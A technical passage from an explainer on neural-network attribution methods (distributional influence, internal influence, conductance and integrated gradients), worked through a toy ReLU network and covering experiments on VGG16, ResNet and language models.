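Linear agreement also makes influence depend on the scale of a unit. Suppose we multiply h1 by 10 in the example network and divide it by 10 inside g. The network computes the same outputs, but the influence of h1 on the line falls from 1/2 to 1/20, which puts it below h2. We can make the same change in any ReLU network by multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. A ranking by influence therefore depends partly on scales that don't affect the network's outputs.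 Scaled influence avoids this because the activation change grows by the same factor as the influence shrinks, so their product stays the same.

Distribution linearity allows positive and negative derivatives to cancel. In f = x1·x2, if x2 is equally likely to be 1 or −1, x1 has an influence of 0 even though the output responds to it at every point. The median has the same problem here, so a critic might prefer the average absolute value of the derivative, although this discards the sign.

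The most serious difficulty is that a derivative depends on how the model behaves at neighbouring points, which may lie outside the data. This conflicts with the reason Leino and colleagues give for distributional marginality, which is that the axiom makes influence depend only on how the model behaves on the data.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives an extreme example, a hypothetical bank that decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, and so discriminates severely against women. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the applicant's score. This term is 0 for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

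They also prove, more generally, that any classifier with bounded derivatives can be replaced by another that agrees with it on all the data but whose gradients are close to almost any chosen target. If the data vary in d directions inside a space of D dimensions, the mean squared error between the gradients and the target, after a suitable rescaling, is at most d/D. For images, d is usually thought to be far smaller than D. Training determines the classifier's behavior only in the directions in which the data vary.

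The same manipulation works on the example network. On the line of inputs, h1 always equals max(2·h2 − 1, 0), so adding 10·(h1 − max(2·h2 − 1, 0)) to g leaves every output on the line unchanged. But the influence of h1 rises from 1/2 to 10.5, and that of h2 falls from 1/4 to −9.75.

These scores correctly describe the modified g, which would respond strongly if h1 moved alone. But they can't summarise behaviour on the data, because the two networks behave identically there. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data, and find that this makes explanations much harder to manipulate. This projected gradient is a different measure from the one in Theorem 1.

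### From inputs to internal units

Two further axioms extend the theorem to units inside the network.

Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence not depend on how we group the other units. Two ways of splitting the network at a layer are equivalent for unit j if the unit computes the same activation in both and setting that activation to any other value has the same effect on the output. In the example network, we could replace the layer (h1, h2) with (h1, x1, x2) and compute the output as h1·x1. The influence of h1 is then the average of x1 on the line, which is still 1/2.

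Slice invariance is weaker than implementation invariance. Suppose two networks each have two units that both compute x. One network outputs the first unit's activation, and the other outputs the second's. The networks compute the same function, but their units have different influences. Slice invariance allows this because changing a unit on its own has different effects in the two networks.

A preprocessing step can be moved into the network, which replaces an input with a unit. For example, the bank's taxes input always equals 0.4 times income, so the bank could drop that input and have the network calculate taxes internally. The unit that calculates taxes must then have the same influence that the input had.

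Theorem 2 states that the formula for internal influence is the only one that satisfies the axioms. The proof isolates unit j by splitting the network at a new layer, which consists of all the original inputs, passed through unchanged, plus h_j. The rest of the network computes the other units from the inputs and combines them with h_j as before. We can then treat h_j as an extra input to this remaining part, one that always equals h_j(x). Theorem 1 gives its influence as the average derivative of the output with respect to h_j. By the preprocessing axiom, the unit has the same influence as this extra input, and by slice invariance, its influence is the same in the original split.

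Leino and colleagues state the theorem in terms of slice invariance and preprocessing alone, but these two axioms are not enough, because a measure that scores every input and unit 0 satisfies both. The proof also needs the three earlier axioms, so every objection to those axioms applies to internal units too.

Later work extended the measure from single units to routes through the network. According to *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023), Lu and colleagues looked for the routes that carry most of the gradient, on average, in a language model that has to match verbs to their subjects. These routes run from unit to unit, whereas the paths in the previous section run from a baseline to an input.

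### The VGG16 experiments

In 2018, Leino and colleagues tested internal influence on VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They wanted to know whether influential units matter for a whole class of pictures, and whether a few such units are enough to recognise the class.

For the first question, they took pictures from five randomly chosen classes and recorded how far the predicted class's score fell as they switched off pixels or units, starting with the highest-scoring. They either removed pixels, ranked by integrated gradients, or set units in the first fully connected layer to 0, ranked by internal influence. That layer has 4,096 units, each of which can draw on the whole image. They ran both versions with a separate ranking for each picture and again with one average ranking for the class.

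The class ranking worked almost as well as the individual rankings for units, but the gap was larger for pixels. This supports the argument for looking inside the network, since units, unlike pixels, keep the same role from one picture to the next.

The output also fell more steeply when Leino and colleagues removed units than when they removed pixels, and they took this as a sign that the units correspond to highly relevant concepts. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because both the intervention and the scoring method change. Removing 1% of the units disables about 41 detectors that have already combined information from across the picture, whereas removing 1% of the pixels leaves small holes in the picture. Crediting internal influence with the steeper fall would require comparing it with another score on the same units.

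Removal is also an imperfect test of influence. Setting a unit to 0 has no effect if its activation is already 0, even if the output is very sensitive to it. In the example network, h1's activation is 0 on the whole lower half of the line.

For the second question, Leino and colleagues built what they call experts. They measured each unit's influence on one class's score, averaged over pictures of that class. They kept the α units with the largest positive influence and the β units with the most negative influence, and set the rest of the layer to 0. The reduced network recognised a picture if the class still came out ahead of all the others. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation. The table gives the recall, which is the share of the class's pictures that each version recognised:

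| Class | Original network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, meaning that no version mistook another picture for a member of the class.

Very few units were needed to recognise a class. For one class, Leino and colleagues report the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for many values of α and β. The full layer scored 0.685, the 16 units with the largest positive influence scored 0.759 on their own, and the best expert, with 512 positive and 512 negative units, scored 0.944. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the layer to match the original network, and recognised nothing with about 1% of the units. A unit can be highly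 active on pictures of chainsaws but have little effect on the "chainsaw" score.

The comparison with activation is fairer than the one with pixels, because both methods use the same layer and intervention. The absolute figures call for more caution, because Leino and colleagues tried many values of α and β, kept those with the best recall, and mention no separate set of pictures for making that choice. Some of the gain probably comes from deleting evidence for rival classes, which makes an expert good at one class and presumably worse at others.

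Later that year, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, used experts to correct classifiers that predict one answer too often. They chose α and β on the training data and measured the results on test data. A VGG16 network trained to label photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not gave the more common label 7.7 percentage points too often. The expert reduced this to 0.2 points, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate dataset with a linear model, the bias fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. On an artificial dataset, the method reduced the bias only from 24.1 to 23.6 points, while a standard penalty on large weights reduced it to 5.7.

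These results provide little evidence about averaging over a distribution, because the experts were built at the network's final layer. The output is a linear function of that layer's units, so by linear agreement each unit's influence is its weight, whatever the distribution of interest.

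## Conductance: the share of an attribution that flows through a unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance measures how much of each input's integrated gradient passes through a unit. It therefore takes account of how the unit responds to the inputs, whereas internal influence does not depend on how far the unit's activation moves.

### Dividing each input's score among the units

With the layer split f(x) = g(h(x)), the chain rule turns ∂f/∂x_i into a sum with one term per unit. Keeping only the term for unit j in the formula for integrated gradients gives the conductance of that unit for input i:

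C_ij = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) dt,

where both derivatives are those at the point x′ + t(x − x′). The total conductance of unit j is the sum of C_ij over all the inputs.

In the example network, both inputs change by 1, and nothing reaches the output until t = 0.5. After that, h1 = 2t − 1 and h2 = t. The output responds to h1 at the rate h2 = t, and h1 responds to x1 at the rate 1, so the part of x1's score that passes through h1 is

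∫ from 1/2 to 1 of t dt = 3/8.

The input x2 has the same effect on h1, so its entry is also 3/8. The input x1 also affects the output through h2, at the rate h1 = 2t − 1, which integrates to 1/4. The last entry is 0 because h2 does not depend on x2.

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| x2 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Column sum | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the input's integrated gradient, because the chain-rule terms add up to ∂f/∂x_i. Each column adds up to the unit's total conductance. Since integrated gradients satisfies completeness, the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′), and so do the conductances of any layer that carries everything that reaches the output. If some connections skip the layer, as they do around the feed-forward units of a transformer, the conductances leave out whatever flows through those connections.

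A unit has zero conductance if the output never responds to it, or if it never responds to the inputs. Conductance also has the same sign as the change in the output. For example, the unit h = −x has an influence of +1 but a conductance of −1.

Conductance also avoids the overshoot of a gradient taken only at the input. Suppose a unit passes x on unchanged and the output is max(h − 1, 0). As x goes from 0 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.1, which is also the unit's conductance, but gradient times activation gives 1.1. (The version in Dhamdhere and colleagues' paper puts the input just below 1, evidently a slip, since the gradient there is 0.)

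Conductances can be added across a group of units. In image networks, Dhamdhere and colleagues add them across each filter, a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture. The filter's conductance for each pixel then helps to show what the filter detects. In the Inception classifier, one filter highlighted glare in photographs of different things, and another highlighted red regions.

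Dhamdhere and colleagues did the same with a network that predicts whether a review is positive. For the sentence "this is not good", three filters had high conductance for the words "not good". The researchers then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network to see whether those filters played the same role in them. The sentences with high conductance through the filters mostly contained negation or toned-down praise, though there were some stray errors. The attribution for "not bad" flowed through a different set of filters.

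### Why the rows do not determine the columns

Suppose we replace the two hidden units with their sum and difference, s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2, and compute the output as (s² − d²)/4. This equals h1·h2, so the network computes the same function as before and the inputs keep their integrated gradients. But the table changes:

| | Through s | Through d | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 11/16 | −1/16 | 5/8 |
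| x2 | 5/16 | 1/16 | 3/8 |
| Column sum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Now one unit has all the conductance. The row sums depend only on the function, while the column sums depend on how the network computes it, so no formula can recover the conductances from the integrated gradients alone.

The second column also shows that a unit with a total of 0 can still carry part of each input's score. Unit d carries −1/16 of x1's score and 1/16 of x2's, and the two cancel.

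### Conductance as a path method

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that total conductance is a path method applied to the hidden layer. The proof starts from the definition:

C_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) dt.

On the straight line, input i moves at the constant speed dx_i/dt = x_i − x′_i. Substituting this speed and moving the sum inside the integral gives

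C_j = ∫₀¹ Σ_i (∂g/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dt) dt.

The factor ∂g/∂h_j is the same for every input, so it can come out of the sum:

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂h_j) · [Σ_i (∂h_j/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dt)] dt.

By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is dh_j/dt, the speed at which the unit's activation changes. Therefore

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dt) dt.

This is the formula for a path method, with g in place of f and activations in place of inputs. The path is h(x′ + t(x − x′)), the curve that the layer's activations trace as the input moves in a straight line.

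In the example network, the activations (h1, h2) go from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2) and then to (1, 1). On the first stretch, only h2 changes, and this does not affect the output because h1 is 0. On the second stretch, h1 rises by 1 and the output's sensitivity to it averages 3/4, so the conductance of h1 is 3/4. On the same stretch, h2 rises by 1/2 and the output's sensitivity to it averages 1/2, so the conductance of h2 is 1/4. These values are the column sums of the first table.

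### The algorithm and its cost

To compute the integral, Shrikumar and colleagues take n evenly spaced steps along the line of inputs. At the end of each step they multiply the gradient with respect to the unit by the change in its activation since the previous point, and they add up the products:

C_j ≈ Σ_k ∂g/∂h_j (at point k) · [h_j (at point k) − h_j (at point k − 1)].

Four steps in the example network give these values:

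| Step in t | Change in h1 | Gradient for h1 | Change in h2 | Gradient for h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The sums are 0.875 for h1 and 0.375 for h2. Their total, 1.25, is too high because the gradients grow during each step and the algorithm uses their values at the end of the step. With 100 steps, the total would be 1.01.

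Captum's code uses the gradient at the start of each step, which in this example gives 0.625 and 0.125, too low by the same amounts. It can also report the gap between the total and f(x) − f(x′). A large gap means the calculation needs more steps, but a small gap does not guarantee that each score is accurate, because errors in different units can cancel.

The new algorithm needs fewer backward passes than the original formula. At each point on the line, one pass from the output gives the gradient for every unit in the layer, and the forward pass has already computed the activations. The original formula also needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every input, which ordinarily takes a separate backward pass for each unit. For a layer of 4,096 units and 50 points on the line, that is more than 200,000 extra passes, while the new algorithm needs 50 in all. Dhamdhere and colleagues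 had reported that their implementation "didn't scale very well", so they limited one experiment to 100 images.

Conductance still takes longer to compute than a method that uses a single gradient. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds for conductance with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. Multiplying one gradient by the total activation change took 14 seconds. They did not time the original version of conductance, and they note that their own code could process the images in more efficient batches.

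The shortcut adds up each column without computing its entries, so it does not show which inputs a unit's conductance came from. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this a significant disadvantage, because they use the entries to interpret units. In Captum, LayerConductance uses the shortcut for a whole layer, and NeuronConductance returns the column of entries for one unit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes conductance as "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals", but notes that recent benchmarks of gradient-based methods omit it. Researchers still use it. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) applied the shortcut to three models that read a search query and a document together and predict whether the document is relevant. Each unit operates on every token (a word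 or piece of a word), so they summed its conductance over the tokens, then averaged over many query-document pairs to find units that matter for the task in general. They also placed most of their points on the part of the line where the output changes. In the example network, this would mean skipping the lower half.

Vast and colleagues scored only attention probabilities and feed-forward units. They argue that the individual coordinates of other transformer activations may have no meaning of their own. This matters because merely recombining two units can move all the conductance to one of them, as the table for s and d shows.

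### A path that bends and turns back

The hidden layer's path is usually not straight, but descriptions of the method sometimes treat it as if it were. In the 2019 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the shortcut as applying integrated gradients to the hidden layer as if it were the input. Taken literally, that means a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the example, which gives each unit 1/2 instead of 3/4 and 1/4. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also writes the path as straight in one line of its derivation, although its final sum is correct.

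The same 2019 paper contains a good argument against using a straight line through the hidden layer. It proposes an axiom called partition consistency: if a group of units depends only on a certain group of inputs, and the remaining units only on the remaining inputs, each group of units should get the same total attribution as its inputs. Take h1 = x1², h2 = x2 and g = √h1 · h2, so that f = x1·x2. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2, so the axiom requires each unit to get 1/2. A straight line through the hidden layer gives h1 only 1/3 and h2 2/3. (The paper prints 2/3 for h1 because a factor of 1/2 is missing.) The activations follow the curve h1 = t², h2 = t, which gives each unit 1/2.

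Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the path must depend on the part of the network below the layer. They do not claim that conductance is the only possible choice, and they acknowledge that proving uniqueness would require another axiom. Partition consistency does not constrain the choice for networks whose units mix all the inputs.

A unit's activation can also reverse direction as the input moves along the line. This cannot happen in the first hidden layer of a ReLU network, because the weighted sum entering each unit changes at a constant rate, but it can happen in later layers. Suppose a network has one input x, which goes from 0 to 1, and a later layer with two units, u and v. Unit u rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0, while v equals x. The output is u·v, which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1.

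The unit u contributes 1/4 as it rises, when v is small, and −3/4 as it falls, when v is large. Its conductance is therefore −1/2, and v's is 1/2. On the only monotone path between the same endpoints, u stays at 0 and both scores are 0, so no average of monotone paths can produce these conductances.

Conductance therefore violates non-decreasing positivity, and the theorem about monotone paths does not cover it. Lundstrom and colleagues take conductance as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful.

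Dhamdhere and colleagues prove a different theorem that allows such paths. If activations take values on a finite grid, any method that is linear and complete, and that gives 0 to units that don't affect the output, must be an average of path methods, with or without reversals. The theorem covers both conductance and the straight line, and gives no reason to prefer either.

### Conductance for part of an image

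Integrated gradients might highlight a face in a photograph, and one might want to know which units are responsible. Lundstrom and colleagues answer this by adding up only the rows of the table that belong to a chosen patch of pixels, S:

C_Sj = Σ_{i in S} C_ij.

The shortcut needs a small change here because all the pixels move together along the line, so the change in a unit's activation from one point to the next mixes the effect of the patch with that of the other pixels. At each point, Lundstrom and colleagues run the network again with only the patch's pixels nudged towards their final values. They multiply the resulting change in activation by the gradient, rescale it to account for the size of the nudge, and add up the results. This takes one extra forward pass per point and no extra backward passes.

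If the patch is a single pixel, the result is one row of the table, so the method recovers some of the detail that the shortcut loses. One can check that the steps are small enough by calculating the scores for the patch and the rest of the image separately and seeing whether they add up to the total conductance.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested both kinds of score on ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They ranked the units in a layer, set them to 0 in order of rank, and observed the effect on the network.

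Lundstrom and colleagues began with total conductance, averaged over the training images. In an early convolutional layer, removing the units with the highest conductance first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy. Removing those with the lowest conductance first preserved accuracy better than removing units at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there because the layer has to serve 1,000 categories.

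When they averaged over pictures of lemons alone, the ranking mattered in both layers. Removing the top units soon stopped the network from recognising lemons. When they removed the lowest-ranked units of the convolutional layer first, accuracy on lemons became very high, but accuracy on the median category was lower than under random removal. That result is ambiguous, because a network that had started labelling many things as lemons would also score well on pictures of lemons.

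For the patch scores, they used a photograph of two traffic lights and drew a box around the right-hand one. The network was originally 98.09% confident in its answer. They removed the top 1% of units in a convolutional layer, ranked either by total conductance or by conductance for the patch, and recalculated the pixels' integrated gradients.

| Units removed | Confidence | Where the integrated gradients fell |
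|---|---|---|
| None | 98.09% | Mostly on and around the right-hand light |
| Top 1% by total conductance | 93.91% | Scattered, positive and negative |
| Top 1% by conductance for the patch | 99.58% | On the left-hand light |

As more units were removed by the patch ranking, the scores inside the box added up to a negative number and those outside to a positive one. The network stayed confident until about half the units were gone. When units were removed by total conductance instead, its confidence fell quickly.

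Part of this result is expected from the way the test works. The patch ranking picks the columns with the largest entries in the patch's rows, so deleting those columns should lower the patch's integrated gradients unless the other entries change to compensate. In the experiment, they did not compensate enough. The rise in confidence is more informative because the ranking does not guarantee it. It suggests that the network could recognise a traffic light from the left-hand one alone, although the evidence comes from a single photograph.

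The result was less striking for a photograph of a fireboat. Removing 1% of the units according to the patch ranking scattered the scores somewhat, but they still concentrated on the leftmost water jets. The totals inside and outside the box moved in the same directions as before.

Lundstrom and colleagues also tried the method on a whole category, using a small network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures. They drew a box around the heel of the sneakers and averaged each unit's patch score over all the sneaker pictures. When they removed units in order from the highest-ranked down, the integrated gradients inside the box initially fell while those outside rose, and a gap between the two remained as they removed more.

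## When one score can be computed from another

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the unit h2 in the example network has an influence of 1/4 and a conductance of 1/4. The unit h1 has an influence of 1/2 but a conductance of 3/4. Both activations change by 1, so multiplying influence by the activation change gives the conductance of h2 but not of h1. The units differ in when their activations rise, with h2 rising steadily along the whole line and h1 only in the second half.

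### At the inputs

Inputs have no such timing problem, because integrated gradients moves all of them at constant speed. If the distribution of interest is uniform on the line from x′ to x, the influence I_i of input i is its average derivative along the line. Integrated gradients multiplies the same average by the input's change, Δx_i = x_i − x′_i, so

IG_i = Δx_i · I_i.

Leino and colleagues describe influence under this distribution as similar to integrated gradients. The only difference is that integrated gradients multiplies by the factor Δx_i. In the example network both inputs change by 1, so their influences equal their integrated gradients, 5/8 and 3/8.

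Dividing an integrated gradient by Δx_i gives back the influence, unless Δx_i is 0. In that case the integrated gradient is 0 whatever the influence was. This happens to the black pixels of the blackbird photograph when the baseline is a black image.

The identity fails on a path that moves an input at varying speed. On Lerma and Lucas's curve, x1 = t² and x2 = 2t³, the path method gives x1 a score of 4/5 for the function x1·x2. The change in x1 is 1 and the function's derivative with respect to x1 averages 1/2 over the time t, so their product is 1/2 instead of 4/5.

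Averaging over several baselines, as Lundstrom and colleagues discuss, also needs care. Take f = x² at the input 1, with two baselines:

| Baseline | Change in x | Influence | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average change times the average influence is 3/4, but the average integrated gradient is 1/2. Getting the correct average requires multiplying the change by the influence for each baseline and then averaging the products.

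### The gap at a hidden unit

Shrikumar and colleagues' formula for conductance leads to an exact expression for the gap. At time t on the line, let D_j(t) be the sensitivity of the output to unit j, ∂g/∂h_j, and let v_j(t) be the speed of the unit's activation, dh_j/dt. Three averages over the line then matter:

- The average of D_j is the unit's influence, I_j.
- The average of v_j is the activation change, Δh_j, because integrating a speed gives the total distance moved.
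- The average of the product D_j·v_j is the conductance, C_j.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high at the same time. Therefore

C_j = Δh_j · I_j + Cov(D_j, v_j),

where

Cov(D_j, v_j) = ∫₀¹ (D_j(t) − I_j) · (v_j(t) − Δh_j) dt.

Multiplying out the brackets in the integral gives C_j − Δh_j·I_j, which proves the identity. Both the derivation and conductance require D_j and v_j to exist at almost every point on the line.

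The first term on the right is scaled influence. The covariance is positive if the activation tends to rise fastest where the output is most sensitive to it, and negative if it tends to rise fastest where the output is least sensitive.

For h1, the sensitivity is t, with an average of 1/2. The speed is 0 in the first half of the line and 2 in the second, with an average of 1. So h1 moves only while the output is more sensitive to it than average. Each half of the line adds 1/8 to the covariance, and the identity reads

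3/4 = 1 · 1/2 + 1/4.

For h2, the speed is always 1, so the covariance is 0 and the conductance equals the scaled influence, 1/4.

Shrikumar and colleagues object to internal influence because it ignores the scale of the activations. Multiplying by the activation change answers that objection, but the scaled influence still differs from conductance by the covariance, because it treats the unit's activation as if it changed at a constant rate along the line.

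Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compare the same two scores in step-by-step form. They study how to find the parts of a language model that carry out a task, and their name for scaled influence is IG, although it is not the integrated gradient of any input. They divide the line into K steps and take the gradient at the start of each. Scaled influence gives every gradient the same weight, Δh_j/K. Conductance weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves in that step. With four steps, the calculation for h1 is:

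| Step in t | Gradient at start | Equal weight | Actual change in h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Equal weights give 0.375, and weighting by the actual changes, as Captum's code does, gives 0.625. Both scores are 0.125 too low, but their difference of 0.25 is already exact because lowering every gradient by the same amount does not change a covariance.

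Wu and colleagues argue for using the actual changes because a gradient describes how the output responds only near the activation value where it was measured. They conclude that scaled influence approximates conductance. Anyone who has stored the gradients and activations at every step can compute either score without running the model again, but the average gradient and total change alone are not enough to recover conductance.

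### How large the gap can be

A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each quantity varies around its average. So

|C_j − Δh_j · I_j| ≤ σ(D_j) · σ(v_j).

For h1, the standard deviation is about 0.289 for the sensitivity and 1 for the speed. The bound is therefore about 0.289, not far above the actual gap of 0.25.

A cruder bound uses only the ranges of the sensitivity and the speed. A standard deviation is at most half the distance between the largest and smallest values, so the gap is at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges. The sensitivity to h1 lies between 0 and 1 and the speed of h1 lies between 0 and 2, so the gap is at most 1/2. This bound is useful when someone knows limits on the derivatives but has not stored their values along the line.

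The conductances of a whole layer add up to f(x) − f(x′), provided no connections skip the layer. The gaps therefore add up to the change in output minus the total scaled influence, which in the example is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. If this remainder is nonzero, at least one unit has a gap, but a remainder of 0 doesn't rule gaps out, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. If we know that every unit except one has no gap, we can find the last unit's conductance by subtracting the other conductances from the change in output. Here h2 has no gap, so its conductance equals its scaled influence of 1/4, and the conductance of h1 must be 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

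Averaging over many inputs can introduce a further discrepancy. Suppose a unit's activation changes by 2 in one picture, where its influence is 1, and doesn't change in a second picture, where its influence is 3. If conductance equals activation change times influence in each picture, the two conductances are 2 and 0, and their average is 1. But the average activation change is 1 and the average influence is 2, so their product is 2. A single influence score for a class of pictures, such as Leino and colleagues used to build their experts, therefore can't give the class's average conductance, even when combined with the average activation change.

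### When the gap is zero

The covariance is 0 if either quantity is constant along the line. Scaled influence then equals conductance exactly.

The sensitivity is constant if the output is a linear function of the layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that if the output is a·h1 + b·h2, the conductances are a·Δh1 and b·Δh2. The influences are the weights a and b, so the scaled influences equal the conductances. This applies to the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier when the quantity of interest is the score for a class, but not when it is the probability calculated from the scores, because that calculation is nonlinear.

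The speed is constant if the activation is a linear function of the inputs, plus perhaps a constant. In the example network, this is true of z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, the value of h1 before the ReLU, so h1 = max(z1, 0). As t goes from 0 to 1, z1 rises from −1 to 1 at a constant speed of 2. The output does not respond to z1 in the first half of the line, where the ReLU gives 0, and responds at the rate x1 = t in the second half. The average response over the whole line is 3/8.

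| Unit | Activation change | Influence | Scaled influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 (before the ReLU) | 2 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| h1 (after the ReLU) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| h2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The conductance is the same for the ReLU's input z1 and its output h1, as the chain rule requires. While the ReLU is active, z1 and h1 change by the same amount and the output is equally sensitive to both. While it is inactive, h1 doesn't change and the output isn't sensitive to z1, so neither adds to its conductance. Scaled influence differs between z1 and h1 because it counts the output's sensitivity to h1 even while h1 isn't changing.

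In the first hidden layer of a ReLU network, a unit's conductance is therefore its influence, measured before the ReLU, multiplied by the change in the weighted sum entering the unit from the baseline to the input. This fails in later layers, where the weighted sums start changing at a different rate whenever a unit in an earlier layer switches on or off.

#### Conditions for using a single gradient

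Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, give conditions under which conductance reduces to something cheaper. They score the hidden units of image classifiers and of networks that model the retina, then look for groups of units that act together. If the output's sensitivity to a unit is constant along the path, its conductance equals the activation change times the gradient at the input. If the unit's own derivatives with respect to the inputs are constant as well, it equals

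Σ_i Δx_i · (∂g/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i),

with both derivatives taken at the input.

The constant-sensitivity condition is the same as the one above. Constant speed does not appear as a separate case, because it makes the average gradient sufficient but not a single gradient. For z1, the activation change times the gradient at the input is 2 · 1 = 2, well above the conductance of 3/4, even though the speed is constant. In the example network neither of Melander and colleagues' conditions holds, and both shortcuts overshoot:

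| Score | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Scaled influence | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Activation change × gradient at the input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input changes × both derivatives at the input | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The shortcuts save time. For 16 layers of ResNet-50 and 50,000 ImageNet pictures, Melander and colleagues took about 4.1 hours to compute integrated gradients at the hidden units with 10 steps, and 1.3 hours to compute a version of activation times gradient.

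Both conditions hold in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added to weighted sums) if the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input of such a network by t multiplies every activation by t, so each activation changes at a constant rate. The same ReLUs stay active along the whole line, so the gradients don't change either. Conductance, scaled influence and activation times gradient are then identical in every layer. Sarpong and Commey list these networks as a case where layer-wise relevance propagation and input times gradient also coincide. The example network is not in this class because it has a constant −1 and its output is a product.

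#### Approximate conditions in language models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* says that scaled influence is a reasonable substitute for conductance when the activation moves by roughly the same amount at each step. The covariance formula supports this but shows that the condition is stricter than necessary, since the substitute also works with uneven steps if the gradient barely changes.

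Steady movement is not something one can assume in a transformer. Llama 3 normalises activations before each layer reads them, dividing each coordinate by

√(ε + the average of the squared coordinates),

where ε is a tiny constant. Suppose the baseline is an embedding of zeros, and the line multiplies the real embedding by t. As soon as t is large enough for ε not to matter, the factor t cancels, and the normalised values stay almost fixed for the rest of the line. Units in the first attention layer that depend only on these values do nearly all their moving at the very start. Their conductance depends on the gradients there, whereas their scaled influence depends on the gradients along the whole line.

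The gap can also vanish when neither quantity is constant. Let x go from 0 to 1, with two units x² and x(1 − x) whose product is the output. The speed of x² increases steadily, but the output's sensitivity to it, x(1 − x), is just as high in the first half as in the second. Their covariance is therefore 0, and both scores for x² are 1/6. One could rely on this kind of balance only after checking the whole line.

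### Branches that add up

When an output is the sum of separate branches, conductance needs no gradients at all. Suppose

F(x) = f_1(y_1(x)) + f_2(y_2(x)) + …,

where each y_b is the activation that enters one branch. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the conductance of y_b is the change in its branch, Δf_b. Two runs of the network are enough to find it.

Wu and colleagues use such sums to argue for conductance over scaled influence. They compare both scores with activation patching, which resets a single activation to its baseline value, lets the others change as usual, and measures the effect on the output. In a sum of branches, patching y_b changes the output by exactly Δf_b. They prove that ranking branches by the size of their conductance always gives the same order as patching, and that scaled influence can rank them differently.

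For example, let F = y_1² + 0.9·y_2, with y_1 = x² and y_2 = x, and let x go from 0 to 1. Patching y_1 lowers the output by 1, and patching y_2 lowers it by 0.9. The conductances are also 1 and 0.9. But the sensitivity to y_1 is 2x², which averages 2/3, so the scaled influences are 2/3 and 0.9. Ranking by scaled influence therefore wrongly puts y_2 above y_1.

The guarantee does not extend to products. In the example network, resetting either h1 or h2 to 0 removes the whole output, so patching ranks them equally, while conductance gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Wu and colleagues argue that sums are still informative, because a transformer adds the outputs of its layers into a running total and because the first-order approximation of any function is a sum. The second argument is weak when the input is far from the baseline. Near (0, 0), the first-order approximation of h1·h2 is 0, which doesn't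 help to score either unit.

### From a layer's influences to the inputs' scores

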